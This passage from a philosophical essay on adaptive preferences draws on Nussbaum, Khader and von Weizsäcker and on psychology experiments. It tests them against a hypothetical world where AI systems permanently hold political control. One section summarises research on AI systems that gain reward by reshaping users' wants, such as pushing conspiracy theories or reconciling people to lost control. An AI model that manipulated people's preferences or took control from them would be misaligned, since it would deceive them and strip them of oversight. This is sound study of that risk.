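3. We do not think a person would have formed it under conditions that were.

In Enoch's example, the hungry wife's wish to give up her food meets all three conditions. A well-fed monk who takes up severe fasting may meet the first but not the other two. The fisherman's dislike of fishing doesn't meet the first, because he can flourish on land.

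Khader deliberately left autonomy out of the definition. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she wanted to treat oppressed people as agents who choose reasonably within narrow limits, and to avoid blaming their cultures for those limits. The hungry wife may have thought hard about her place in the family. If we say her preference is not really her own, we give ourselves a reason to discount what else she tells us about her life. Khader can accept that the woman reasons well and still point out that she doesn't get enough to eat.

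The definition therefore depends on a view about what flourishing is. Khader limits the definition to basic flourishing, on which cultures agree more than they do about the good life as a whole. She also asks practitioners who suspect an adaptive preference to talk with the people concerned to find out how it affects them, and then to look for a remedy together. She calls this deliberative perfectionism. Perfectionism is the view that public action may rest on judgements about which ways of living are good. Terlazzo (2014), in *The perfectionism of Nussbaum's adaptive preferences*, finds perfectionism in Nussbaum too. This is awkward for Nussbaum, who offers her list as one that people with very different ideas of the good life can all accept.

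On Jessica Begon's alternative account, a preference formed without some important opportunity may be a poor guide to what the person is owed, because people rarely demand what they have never had. It can still be rational, and a good guide to what would suit her now. A woman who has built her life around her home may be right that a job would make her miserable, but society may still owe her the chance to have one. Begon can thus give weight to a person's contentment where Khader's definition would exclude it.

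In later work, Terlazzo makes the verdict on a person's life depend on when it is judged. Some experiences are transformative, meaning they change what a person values. After such an experience, a woman may come to prefer a life that is bad for her by her earlier values but good for her by her present ones, and both judgements can be correct.

These accounts would treat the contented people of the locked-in world differently. On Begon's account, their contentment could be good evidence that their lives suit them but poor evidence that nobody owed them a say. On Terlazzo's, someone who campaigned against the loss of human control and later made peace with it would have two standpoints from which to judge her life, while someone born after the loss would have only one.

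### Bad options, bargains and dismissed testimony

H. E. Baber thinks philosophers have misread women like Jayamma. A woman who takes an underpaid job because there is no other prefers bad pay to none, but she would take a better-paid job if someone offered it. So a theory on which people do well by getting what they want can explain why she is badly off without a list of capabilities, since she gets only something she ranks low. She can prefer equal wages without longing for them, because a preference can be a disposition to choose something if it becomes available. On this reading, the women in Nussbaum's stories who seized new opportunities had wanted them all along.

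That reading is less convincing where women had to learn to want something, as the women in Andhra Pradesh learned to want a health visitor. If we say that a person already has every want she would acquire under better conditions, we are using those conditions as the standard and have to explain what makes them better. *When Microcredit Doesn’t Empower Poor Women* also discusses women whose preferences neither Baber nor Nussbaum can easily explain. These women still prefer a subordinate place after gaining access to small loans, an apparently empowering asset. The essay seeks an explanation in their need for social recognition.

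Baber's objection helps divide the people of the locked-in world into two groups. Those who would accept a say if they had to give up nothing for it have an unmet preference, and even a pure desire theorist can count that as a loss. The dispute is about those who would refuse even then.

Uma Narayan objects to the picture of women as either prisoners or dupes of patriarchy. She discusses women of the Sufi Pirzada community in Old Delhi, who live in seclusion and veil when they go out. They resent some of this, including the limits on their education and movement, but they also value the standing that veiling gives them and know the consequences of defiance. Narayan describes them as bargaining, accepting things they don't want along with things they do because they lack the power to separate the two.

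Khader's account can accommodate most of this. Robeyns lists three mistakes that Khader warns against: treating an outside constraint as a fact about someone's psychology, misreading a trade-off between different parts of well-being, and failing to recognise flourishing in an unfamiliar culture or class. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* goes further and argues that forced trade-offs are not adaptive preferences at all. In its opening case, a mother who cannot feed her daughter sees marriage to a financially stable man as the girl's only way to survive, so the mother's wants are not the problem. But women who bargain shrewdly may still have very little to bargain with, so Narayan's point is a stronger objection to diagnosing their minds than to claiming that they lack capabilities.

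Elizabeth Barnes raises a different worry. Many disabled people say that their lives are good and that they do not wish to be rid of their disabilities. A critic who attributes this to adaptation has assumed that disability is bad, which is what they dispute. Barnes adds that the same reasoning would let us dismiss gay people or women who say they are glad to be as they are, since both groups have often faced narrower options, so we cannot decide which of these groups to believe by appealing to adaptation.

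The best reply separates a person's body from her opportunities. Nussbaum argues that wheelchair users have trouble getting about because ramps and lifts are missing, not simply because of their impairments. Anyone can call for ramps without claiming that life in a wheelchair is worse or that a contented wheelchair user is deceived. Begon's distinction between what people are owed and how well they live supports the same conclusion. The reply works less well for some other items on Nussbaum's list. The fourth capability includes being able to use the senses, and a theorist who concluded from this that deaf people must be badly off would be making the mistake Barnes describes.

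Dale Dorsey thinks adaptation is a distraction, because how a person came to want something doesn't explain why it is bad for her. It would be just as bad if she had wanted it from birth or chosen it after long study, and it doesn't matter if she adapted to want something that isn't bad for her, as with Nussbaum and the opera.

This seems largely correct as a point about value, and it is less of a problem for Khader and Nussbaum than for Elster, because they both judge a preference partly by whether the person lacks something important. Adaptation still explains why deprived people may report being satisfied. It also suggests a remedy, since a woman who formed her preference under bad conditions may revise it under better ones, whereas the monk probably won't. But Barnes and Dorsey together show that the test case needs a separate argument that having no say is bad for people. It isn't enough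 to show that they became content because they had no say.

### Deprivation without permission to override

Nussbaum argues that governments should aim at capability and leave functioning to each person. A state can protect an Amish woman's right to vote without making her vote. This is Nussbaum's answer to the common charge that feminists who criticise women's existing wants are being undemocratic by telling real women what is good for them. She also describes Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil but wanted other women to have the choice, and vehemently opposed a campaign to make veiling compulsory.

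Nussbaum answers the charge that diagnosing adaptive preferences is colonial by citing Jawaharlal Nehru, who made the same diagnosis of his own people. In an argument for independence written from a British prison, he compared India to a large country house where the British had the best rooms and Indians the servants' quarters. He wrote that most Indians had accepted this as natural and that their highest ambition was promotion within the house.

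As with the fisherman, judging Jayamma to be badly off does not give anyone permission to overrule her. Forcing her to leave the kiln would be wrong, but her employer could pay women equally without overruling any of her decisions. Nussbaum also separates justifying the list from enforcing it on other states. She thinks the list is a valid basis for persuasion everywhere, but would allow military or economic sanctions only in response to grave crimes against humanity.

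Nussbaum's view still overrides what a majority wants for everyone, though not what any of its members does with her own life. She wants to prevent majorities from taking away the central capabilities, and cites with approval the Indian Supreme Court's doctrine that some features of the constitution are so essential that even an amendment cannot remove them. On her view, a contented majority in the locked-in world could not legitimately give up political control on behalf of the minority who still want a say.

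### The locked-in world and the ten capabilities

Most of Nussbaum's list could be fully met in the locked-in world. Its people are safe and prosperous, so they could live long, healthy lives, go where they like without fear of assault, and decide for themselves whether to have children. They could love their families, keep animals, play, and treat each other as equals. The material half of the tenth capability is a little less certain. People could own houses and land, but for Nussbaum, working as a human being includes exercising practical reason, and few jobs might allow that if AI systems made every important decision.

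If the systems deliberately shape people's wants, more of the capabilities on the list may be at risk. The fourth capability includes free expression, which is worth less if the systems choose what anyone gets to hear. The fifth includes being able to grieve, long for things and feel justified anger. A programme that soothed people until they could no longer mourn the loss of human control would damage their emotional capability even if it left them cheerful.

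Practical reason is contested because it can be taken to cover more or less of a life. A woman who adjusts without the systems' help can still decide what matters to her, choose a faith or a career, and change her mind. If practical reason concerns only the plan of her own life, she has it. But her idea of the good may include helping to change her society's laws, and then she can form a plan and reflect on it but has no chance of carrying it out. If the systems shape her wants, it is unclear whether she can even form a plan and reflect on it. According to Nussbaum, the practical reason on her list is a normative notion that emphasises the critical activity of reason, and many people's actual reasoning does not match it. So a contented person who never questions the closure may still have this capability, but she lacks it if the systems have made her unable to question the closure.

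The locked-in world seems to clearly fail on political control, because the tenth capability requires effective participation. Elections might continue, but they could not change which laws apply. A voter there would be the reverse of the Amish woman, because he votes but lacks the capability that voting is supposed to exercise. A single vote almost never decides an election in a large democracy either, as a defender of the locked-in world could point out. But voters in a democracy can remove a government together, while voters in the locked-in world could not change anything important even if they all acted together.

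A better defence is that Nussbaum's wording covers only the choices that govern a person's life. Whether humanity ever leaves the Earth makes no difference to a baker with no interest in space. The tenth capability might therefore survive a lock-in that fixed only such remote matters and left laws, schools and housing to people. This defence fails in the test case because the systems decide the laws as well.

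Someone could also deny that political control belongs on the list, which Nussbaum describes as open to revision. The locked-in world would raise doubts about her reasons for including it. She writes in *Women and Human Development* that if the vast majority of people did not want the central capabilities over a long period, there might still be arguments that they were good for people, but one very important political reason for them would be gone. She does not expect this, because she thinks culture can blunt but not remove the structure of human nature, and that regimes that deny people health, security or liberty are therefore unstable. But the locked-in world is stable by stipulation, and it could satisfy nearly all the desires she names as relatively permanent, which are for food, mobility, security, health and the use of reason.

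Nehru's comparison with the country house also works differently in the locked-in world. For him, seeing that one had adapted was the start of a search for independence, because Indians were wrong to think British rule inevitable. People in the locked-in world would be right to think their position inevitable, and seeing how they had come to accept it would not give them a way out. Nussbaum would still call their society unjust. But she presents the ten capabilities as a political account of what people are due, and expressly not as a complete account of human flourishing, so someone could agree with her about the injustice and still think that many of these people live well.

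## Formal models of welfare when preferences change with the options

Nussbaum could discount some of people's wants because she had a list to check them against. Most economists would rather judge an economy by the preferences of the people in it than have anyone decide for them which goods matter. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, calls this normative individualism and asks whether it can still hold given that circumstances change what people want.

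In the standard theory, a person has one ranking of all the situations she might be in, and is better off in whichever she ranks higher. The ranking is consistent, so if she prefers B to A and C to B, she also prefers C to A. A series of changes she welcomes one by one can therefore never bring her back to where she started. Economists often represent such a ranking with numbers called utilities. Usually only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 2 and 1 represent the same preference as 200 and 1.

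All this assumes that the ranking stays the same while the situation changes. At eighteen the fisherman ranked fishing above warehouse work, and at forty he ranks it below. Whether the closure made him better off depends on which ranking we use, and the closure itself may have produced the later one. Von Weizsäcker compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the length of the table. He thinks this difficulty explains why economists clung to fixed preferences. In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that everyone has the same preferences.

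### Two worlds and four verdicts

Suppose a person can value a world from 0 to 10. People can still change their society's direction in the open world, but not in the closed one. The unadapted person has the wants she had before the closure, and the adapted person is the same woman after living with it for many years. The numbers are invented.

| | Open world | Locked-in world |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted person | 6 | 1 |
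| Adapted person | 3 | 9 |

The open world is better by her initial preferences, 6 to 1. The closure did not shape these preferences, so using them to judge it avoids justifying the closure by its own effects. But this rule lets what she wanted as a young woman determine what is good for her at sixty, even though she may have learned a good deal in between.

We could instead judge each world by how well it satisfies the wants she has while living in it. The open world then scores 6 and the locked-in world 9, so the locked-in world is better. This requires comparing numbers from two different sets of wants. If we halve both of the adapted person's numbers, to 1.5 and 4.5, she still prefers the locked-in world and would make all the same choices. But the open world now scores higher, 6 to 4.5. We cannot tell from her choices between the two worlds which scale is right, so the verdict depends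 on some further way of comparing how satisfied she is at different times.

The adapted person's preferences also favour the locked-in world, by 9 to 3. Both numbers are on her scale, so this requires no comparison between scales. Judging by her preferences gives the same result here as judging by satisfaction at the time, but the two can differ. If she valued the locked-in world at only 5, she would still prefer it to the open world, though she would be less satisfied than she was before the closure.

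A more cautious rule approves a change only if the unadapted and the adapted person both prefer it. They never agree in this example, so society should stay as it is, whether open or locked in, even if someone found a way to reopen a locked-in one. The rule takes everyone's preferences into account, but its verdict depends entirely on where people start.

Two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about which world is better, because they disagree about whose wants count. Anyone who thinks a life goes well when desires are satisfied also has to decide whose wants count.

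The table also assumes that the woman's values have changed, but sometimes it may be her beliefs that have changed. If the fox comes to believe that the grapes are sour, he may walk away while liking sweet grapes as much as ever, and we could ask what he would want if he knew the truth. If he has lost his taste for sweetness, knowing the truth would make no difference. In the locked-in world, the man who says people were never fit to govern may have changed his beliefs, while a woman who no longer cares who governs has changed her values. Hill (2007), in *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes*, says that logicians' existing theories of preference change offer no firm way to analyse the fox's change of heart, and compares three formal models of it. Hill's wider concern is how a person's decisions in one situation bear on her decisions in another, which is harder to work out when there are several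 of each.

### Von Weizsäcker's result

Von Weizsäcker thinks economists don't need to assume that preferences are fixed, as long as they change in a regular enough way. He calls the required pattern "adaptive preferences", meaning a bias towards one's present position. If someone with this bias lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris after she has moved there and got used to it.

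Let *x* and *y* be two situations. The preferences induced by *x* are the ones a person would settle into if she stayed in *x*. Her preferences are adaptive if, whenever she prefers *y* to *x* under the preferences induced by *x*, she also prefers *y* to *x* under those induced by *y*. The same must hold for finding *y* at least as good as *x*. Fixed preferences meet this definition because they are the same in both situations.

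Von Weizsäcker's sense is wider than Elster's. It includes a man who grows fonder of his village every year, even if he could leave whenever he liked. In an earlier paper, *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), von Weizsäcker nevertheless sees a close relation between the two senses, because people who discount what they cannot get will also tend to rate their actual situation above the alternatives.

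The woman in the example fits the definition because it constrains only moves that a person finds attractive beforehand, and she finds neither move attractive. Each world shapes her wants so that she prefers it, and she would therefore never choose to move to the other.

Von Weizsäcker asks whether, in a pair of situations like this, an economist must advise people to stay in whichever one they are in. He resists that conclusion because economics has traditionally aimed at reform. Perhaps a person who would refuse to move directly from one situation to the other could get there in small steps, each an improvement by the preferences she has when she takes it. If no such route led back, the destination would in one sense be better.

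He calls such a route an improving sequence. Improving sequences would be a poor measure of progress if they could lead back to where they started, and adaptive preferences alone do not rule this out. His counterexample has three situations, A, B and C. Someone used to A ranks them B, A, C, from best to worst. Someone used to B ranks them C, B, A, and someone used to C ranks them A, C, B. Every ranking is consistent and the preferences are adaptive, but a person could go from A to B to C and back to A, judging each move an improvement.

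To exclude such circles he adds three assumptions about baskets of goods, which stand in for situations:

- Continuity means that very small changes in the baskets or in the person's wants do not reverse a preference.
- Non-satiation means that she prefers more of every good to less.
- Regularity concerns the curves that connect baskets a person values equally. If two different sets of wants give two different curves through the same basket, the curves meet only there. When there are more than two goods, it must also be possible to replace any improving detour with a more direct one, through a mixture of the first and last baskets.

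His main proof uses a simplified model in which a person's wants in each period are determined by what she consumed in the period before. Under the three assumptions, if her preferences are adaptive, no improving sequence returns to its starting point. The converse needs a different condition, that what she finally settles on with a given budget does not depend on her initial wants. If this holds and no improving sequence returns to its starting point, her preferences are adaptive. There is also a fixed ranking, *V*, that puts *y* above *x* exactly when an improving sequence leads from *x* to *y*. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) states more briefly that improving sequences never return to their starting point if and only if preferences are adaptive.

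The full proof is long, but a short one works if utilities can be compared across different wants. It assumes that every situation is worth most to the person who is used to it. Moving to a situation she prefers raises her utility, and getting used to the new situation cannot lower it. Her utility is therefore higher at the end of the sequence than at the beginning, so she cannot be back where she started. The invented numbers satisfy this assumption, because the open world is worth 6 to the person used to it and 3 to the other, while the locked-in world is worth 9 to the person used to it and 1 to the other.

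### Progress in small steps

We can add a halfway world in which AI systems run the courts and the economy but people can still take back control. These numbers are invented too.

| | Open | Halfway | Locked-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to the open world | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Used to the halfway world | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Used to the locked-in world | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Someone in the open world accepts the halfway world because she values it at 7 and her own at 6. Once she is used to it, she values the locked-in world at 8 and the halfway world at 7, so she moves again, and then has no wish to go back. By von Weizsäcker's measure, both moves are progress. Yet at the start she valued the locked-in world at 1 and would have refused to enter it directly. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might look like this to the people going through it.

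Von Weizsäcker would defend the measure with what he calls the improvement axiom, the assumption that people choose an improving sequence over staying where they are, even though they know their wants will change along the way. He considers this assumption rather weak, and it is plausible for someone deciding whether to accept a higher income. It is much less plausible for the woman in the open world. If she could see where the first step would lead, she would probably refuse it, since she has no reason to welcome coming to like something she now thinks is terrible. The axiom seems acceptable only when people do not strongly object to who they would become.

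If only the open and locked-in worlds are available, the converse result does not apply, because where the woman ends up depends on where she began. Von Weizsäcker accepts that a person in this position may well settle on the best of the nearby options but not the best overall. His theory then does not guarantee a ranking of the two worlds.

He also thinks that bias towards the present makes people in democracies vote for stagnation. Markets escape this, in his view, because an entrepreneur can introduce a product that most people would have voted against, and they may agree that it was an improvement once their wants have changed. This describes many inventions fairly. But if later agreement is enough to justify a change, it would also justify locking people in, provided they adapted. Customers who still dislike a new product can usually refuse it, but the minority who want a say in the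 locked-in world cannot opt out.

Von Weizsäcker's result does not cover people whose preferences shift away from what they have. He calls such preferences anti-adaptive, and admits that a series of apparent improvements might lead someone who values change for its own sake back to where they started. Elster cites a more extreme example, from von Weizsäcker's first paper on the subject in 1971, of how one can "improve oneself to death".

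An example with invented quantities shows how this could happen. A man always craves whichever food he has had less of. He has four fish and eight loaves, and gladly exchanges them for six fish and four loaves. Now tired of fish, he accepts three fish and five loaves, and then, tired of bread, four fish and two loaves. He welcomed every exchange, but he ends with the same number of fish as he started with and six fewer loaves.

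As evidence that real preferences are adaptive, von Weizsäcker cites studies of consumer demand, which find that people who have consumed more of something tend to want more of it later, as his theory predicts. This makes the assumption reasonable for much ordinary shopping, but it is little evidence that people would grow fonder of a political order they could not leave. Even where people do adapt, Elster's question in *Sour grapes* remains, because the wants produced by each step may guide the next, even in an improving sequence that never goes in circles.

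### An AI system that can change its own score

In von Weizsäcker's model, people's wants change because of what they consume, and nobody is trying to change them. An AI system trained to please people may have an incentive to change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends a standard model of decision-making to cover this possibility.

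The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A reward function scores each step. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total score. Because the reward function never changes, it is clear whose judgement the total represents.

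Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written *θ*, to the model. It includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each *θ* has its own reward function, and an action can change *θ* as well as the world. The same action may score high under one *θ*'s reward function and low under another's. They call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Treating *θ* as one more fact about the world would not remove the ambiguity, because someone would still have to decide which *θ*'s reward function to use.

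Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, he scores being shown one at −100 and wants the system never to do it, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. If the system shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, scores being shown more at 100, and wants the system always to show them. When the system stops, he returns to his natural state.

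Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment, each with a different rule for which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each definition either tends to lead to undesirable influence or is so risk-averse that doing nothing is the only acceptable action in many settings.

The real-time objective scores each step by what the person wants at that moment, which rewards a system for influencing those wants. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0. Showing Bob conspiracy theories for three steps then earns −100 + 100 + 100, a total of 100, so under this objective the system should convert him. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase its reward. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained this way implicitly use the real-time objective when they count clicks as reward. A person clicks according to what she wants at the time, including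 anything earlier recommendations led her to want.

The invented numbers for the two worlds give a similar result. Suppose a woman values the locked-in world at 1 in the first year and, because she has adapted, at 9 in every later year. Over two years the locked-in world scores 10 and the open world 12. Over three years the locked-in world leads by 19 to 18, and its lead grows by 3 points every year after that. A system that used this objective could also gain by speeding up her adaptation. If she would have taken ten years to adapt unaided and the system cut that to one, it would gain 8 points a year for nine years.

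Carroll and colleagues find that limiting how far ahead a system plans is a useful but imperfect control. Under weak conditions, real-time scoring over a long enough period always creates an incentive to influence people. A system that planned over only two years would leave the world open, but shortening the period can create other incentives, such as to choose whatever changes someone's mind fastest.

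Scoring everything by the person's final wants can be abused in the same way. Suppose Alice asks her assistant, for health reasons, to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does, so it ends up supporting her unhealthy eating. She is sincerely content with this, though it would have horrified her when she made the request.

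Using the person's initial wants removes the system's incentive to make her easier to please, but it can give the system an incentive to prevent her from changing, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If a man endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences might encourage those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them himself.

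Satisfying people's initial wants can also mean pushing them into lives they will dislike. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does not pursue it. An assistant that acted only to fulfil his present ambition would motivate him to become a poet, even though he would hate the life.

In the locked-in world, the comparison depends on when the initial wants are recorded. The initial wants of a woman who lived through the closure favour the open world by 6 to 1, but those of her daughter, born afterwards, may already favour the locked-in world by 9 to 3. A system that faithfully served the daughter's wants would help to keep her as she was.

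One of Carroll and colleagues' own definitions rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. If this means that all the person's possible selves must approve, the system could not convert Bob, because he objects in his natural state. Like the rule that the unadapted and adapted person must agree, this definition would also prevent the system from closing the open world or reopening the closed one. The drawback is that a teacher could not introduce a reluctant pupil to music if the pupil would now rather be left alone, however much he might later love it.

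If we judge a person's welfare by the wants she would have had without the systems' influence, the result depends on what counts as no influence. If the systems had closed the world and then left people to themselves, many might have adapted anyway, so on this baseline the closure could look acceptable and only the shaping of their wants objectionable. If the systems had never closed the world, she would have kept the wants that favour the open world.

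Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a definitive way to define the best policy when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of how to treat someone whose wants are changing. This is less reassuring when the helper is a system that is far better than a friend at changing minds and that nobody can dismiss.

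### Regulating how preferences change

The 2026 workshop paper *Constructive Alignment* focuses on how people's preferences change rather than on which preferences to maximise. It treats alignment as a problem of steering the path these preferences take, using control theory, the mathematics of steering something that changes over time. Any system that people use heavily will influence this path, so the aim is to keep that influence within acceptable limits. The paper gives five conditions: a person's values should develop coherently, she should endorse them on reflection, they should rest on sound knowledge, influence on them should be limited to guard against manipulation, and the process should leave her empowered under uncertainty.

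These conditions distinguish cases that look the same in a table of final satisfaction. If a woman adjusted to the locked-in world unaided, her case could meet the first three. If the systems chose what she read in order to reconcile her to it, their influence on her was not bounded against manipulation, even if she now values that world at 9. Both cases seem to fail on empowerment if it includes being able to change society's course, but the unaided case might pass if it means only being able to run one's own life well.

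The paper also divides preferences into four layers, which makes a single number for each world look too simple: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. A man who thinks of himself as a free citizen might score the locked-in world very high for comfort and very low for his identity. To reduce these scores to a 9, somebody has to decide how much each layer counts. Systems that set out to raise the total could do so by making him more comfortable, without addressing his deeper commitments.

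*Constructive Alignment* cites research showing that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them, so we can't assume that the numbers in a model exist before we ask. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the odds are the same. The same person might therefore value the open world differently when asked about "having a say" than when asked about "being responsible for running society". Asking people repeatedly whether they are content could itself affect what they want.

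This usefully extends the 2024 model to cover how wants formed as well as which ones a system satisfies. But each of the five conditions is itself a value judgement. For instance, whether an anti-smoking campaign counts as manipulation depends partly on whether we think discouraging smoking is right.

### The same numbers in another story

A girl raised in a strict sect expects to stay. She values life in the sect at 6 and life outside it at 1. Her family moves to a city against her will, and she goes to school and then university. At thirty she values the old life at 3 and the new one at 9. These are the numbers in the first table. Her initial preferences favour the sect and her later ones favour the city, so if both must favour a move to justify it, she should have stayed. Most of us would trust the woman of thirty more than the girl, though in the locked-in world many of us would trust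 the unadapted person.

Carroll and colleagues make the same observation about Bob. The influence on him can come to seem desirable if the story changes, even when the mathematics stays the same. They conclude that a model's structure may not be enough to identify the correct definition of alignment. A model can show that a verdict in favour of the locked-in world depends on giving authority to later wants, or on comparing a 9 with somebody else's 6, but it cannot show that later wants deserve that authority.

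The woman in the city has met people who live differently, and she could go back to the sect if she chose. The people in the locked-in world cannot go back, and may have heard only what the systems let them hear. A modeller could include these differences and give extra weight to wants formed with good information and a way out. The calculation would then favour the city and might favour the open world, because the modeller had already decided that information and a way out matter.

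## Experiments on how people come to like what they cannot change

In the invented tables, a woman's score for the locked-in world rises from 1 to 9 once she is used to it. Psychologists have tested on a small scale whether losing an option really changes people's wants in this way. They have taken prints away from photography students, told voters who was about to win an election, and told drivers that the government was about to restrict them.

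### Prints that students could not exchange

In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), Gilbert and Ebert taught 64 Harvard students to take and develop black-and-white photographs. Each student made large prints of two photographs that meant something to them, then had to give one up, supposedly for the project's files in England. The researchers told some students that they could swap the prints during the next few days, and told the others that the choice was final because the print was about to be mailed. Some students then predicted how they would feel about the two prints in four days. The rest reported how they actually felt roughly three days after choosing, and again after roughly eleven.

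Before and after choosing, students rated how much they preferred one print to the other on a 17-point scale. Those who could not swap grew fonder of the print they had kept, compared with those who could. Whether the choice was final accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how preferences changed (*r* = 0.45). The difference was nearly as large on the later measurement (*r* = 0.39, *p* = .06). By then the chance to swap had expired, so everyone's choice was final, but the students who had once had that chance still had not grown as fond of their prints as the others had.

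The students who made predictions expected no difference. Those who lived with the choice don't seem to have noticed one either, since both groups were equally glad to be in their own situation. Only one student asked to swap, and Gilbert and Ebert left her out of the analysis.

These students knew whether the choice was final before they made it, so those with only one chance may have chosen more carefully. To rule this out, Gilbert and Ebert ran a second study with 60 students, who ranked nine art posters and chose between the ones they had ranked third and fourth. They learned only afterwards whether they could exchange the poster within a month. Fifteen minutes later, students who could not exchange it ranked it higher than before (*r* = 0.54), but those who could did not (*r* = 0.08). The difference between the groups was *r* = 0.37. Again, students asked to predict the effect did not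 expect one.

Gilbert and Ebert described both versions of the poster study to 89 other students and asked which they would rather take part in. About 66% chose the version that allowed exchanges, in which people had ended up less satisfied, and 84% thought the average student would choose it.

The main comparisons rest on 24 students in the first study and 29 in the second. By a standard approximation, the true effect could be between about 0.06 and 0.72 for the prints, and between roughly 0 and 0.65 for the posters. The second study supports the first, but only a much larger replication by other researchers could show how strong the effect is.

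Gilbert and Ebert explain this by what they call the psychological immune system. People first try to change an outcome they dislike, and they change how they see it only if that fails. A woman who has a dull blind date looks for another partner, but after a dull conversation with her husband she reminds herself that he has a good heart. Because people don't foresee this change of view, they overestimate how much a bad outcome will upset them. If so, someone in the open world who predicts that a lock-in would make her miserable for life may well be wrong.

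A person who would come to like an outcome she cannot change is not necessarily wrong to want to avoid it. Gilbert and Ebert argue that wanting to keep one's options open is sometimes foolish, because it can make people less satisfied with what they have. That criticism is fair if someone wants the right to exchange a poster only so that she will enjoy her poster more. But a person may want a say in her society's future for other reasons, such as protecting her children or correcting mistakes. Gilbert and Ebert also accept that being able to change one's mind is valuable when people know little about what they are choosing, and that some people enjoy having the option.

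### Cognitive dissonance and the free-choice method

The best-known explanation of such changes is the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger published in 1957. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done, and they reduce the discomfort by changing one of the things in conflict. For example, a student who cannot get back a good print she gave up can decide that it was badly lit. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2019) similarly describes rationalisation as a process in which a person acts, then invents beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and often comes to hold them.

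Dissonance theory does not clearly predict what happened to the photography students. Being stuck with a print might increase a student's need to like it. But Gilbert and Ebert point out that a student who could have swapped and didn't has in effect chosen the same print twice, which might also make her like it more.

Researchers usually study how choosing affects liking with the free-choice method, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls. For half a century, many psychologists took the widening gap as evidence that choosing had changed what people liked.

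In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the gap between people's ratings of what they chose and what they rejected can widen even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman's real liking for two prints stays at 6.4 and 5.6 out of 10, but her ratings vary a little from day to day. On the first day she happens to give both a 6. She then chooses the one she really likes better. When she rates them again, her ratings will average 6.4 and 5.6, so the gap will have grown from 0 to 0.8. Her choice revealed a preference that her first ratings had missed, but it did not cause the gap to grow.

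Researchers can correct for the problem by having a second group rate the items twice before choosing. Their choice comes too late to affect either rating, so any widening in that group must be an artefact, and researchers can subtract it from the widening in the first group. Another method is to have people choose without knowing which item they are choosing, so that their existing preferences cannot influence the choice. In a 2021 meta-analysis of 43 studies with corrected designs, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman still found a moderate effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Choosing something therefore seems to make people like it more, though we cannot tell from the older studies by how much.

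The artefact does not explain Gilbert and Ebert's poster result. After the students had chosen, Gilbert and Ebert decided at random who could exchange their posters, so day-to-day variation in the rankings should have affected both groups equally.

A second standard method, induced compliance, has fared worse. Researchers ask people to write an essay in favour of something they oppose. According to dissonance theory, people who feel they agreed freely should change their views more than people who were told to write, because being told gives them an excuse. In 2024, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues published a test of this prediction by 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. Feeling free to refuse made no significant difference to people's attitudes. Writing the essay did shift attitudes compared with writing about a neutral topic, but people may just have been persuaded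 by their own arguments.

This is a serious problem for the idea that discomfort about one's own free choices causes the change. It matters less for the locked-in world, because people there did not choose to lose their options. If they come to like the loss, the explanation has to cover things that happen to people without their choosing.

Most dissonance experiments are further limited because they give participants only one way to deal with a conflict, usually changing a rating, and measure how much they use it. Outside the laboratory, someone who has lost something can also complain, think about other things, or try to get it back.

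### Outcomes that come to seem likely

Earlier studies had found that people tend to rate events they consider likely as more desirable, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. This could be wishful thinking, in which people expect what they want, or rationalisation, in which they come to want what they expect. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) separated the two by changing what people expected.

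In the week before the American presidential election of 2000, researchers gave a short survey to 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. It began with a forecast, supposedly from a group of experts who had predicted the last four elections to within 1%. The forecast had five versions, ranging from a 51–43 victory for Al Gore to a 51–43 victory for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable it would be for each man to become president, on a scale from 1 to 9.

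Republicans rated Bush as less desirable when he seemed likely to lose, which Kay and colleagues call sour grapes. They also rated Gore as more desirable when he seemed likely to win, which is known as sweet lemons. Democrats likewise rated Gore as less desirable as his chances fell. Their higher ratings of Bush as his chances rose were only marginally significant (*p* = .07), and the reported test statistic does not match that *p*-value, so one of the two must be wrong. People who supported neither party showed no clear change, which Kay and colleagues take to mean that only those who care about an outcome need to rationalise it.

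The changes were small compared with the difference between the parties, so a Democrat who expected Bush to win might mind a little less but would still typically rate his presidency lower than a Republican would. Party accounted for roughly 42% of the variation in how people rated a Bush presidency, and the forecast for about 4%, as calculated from the printed statistics.

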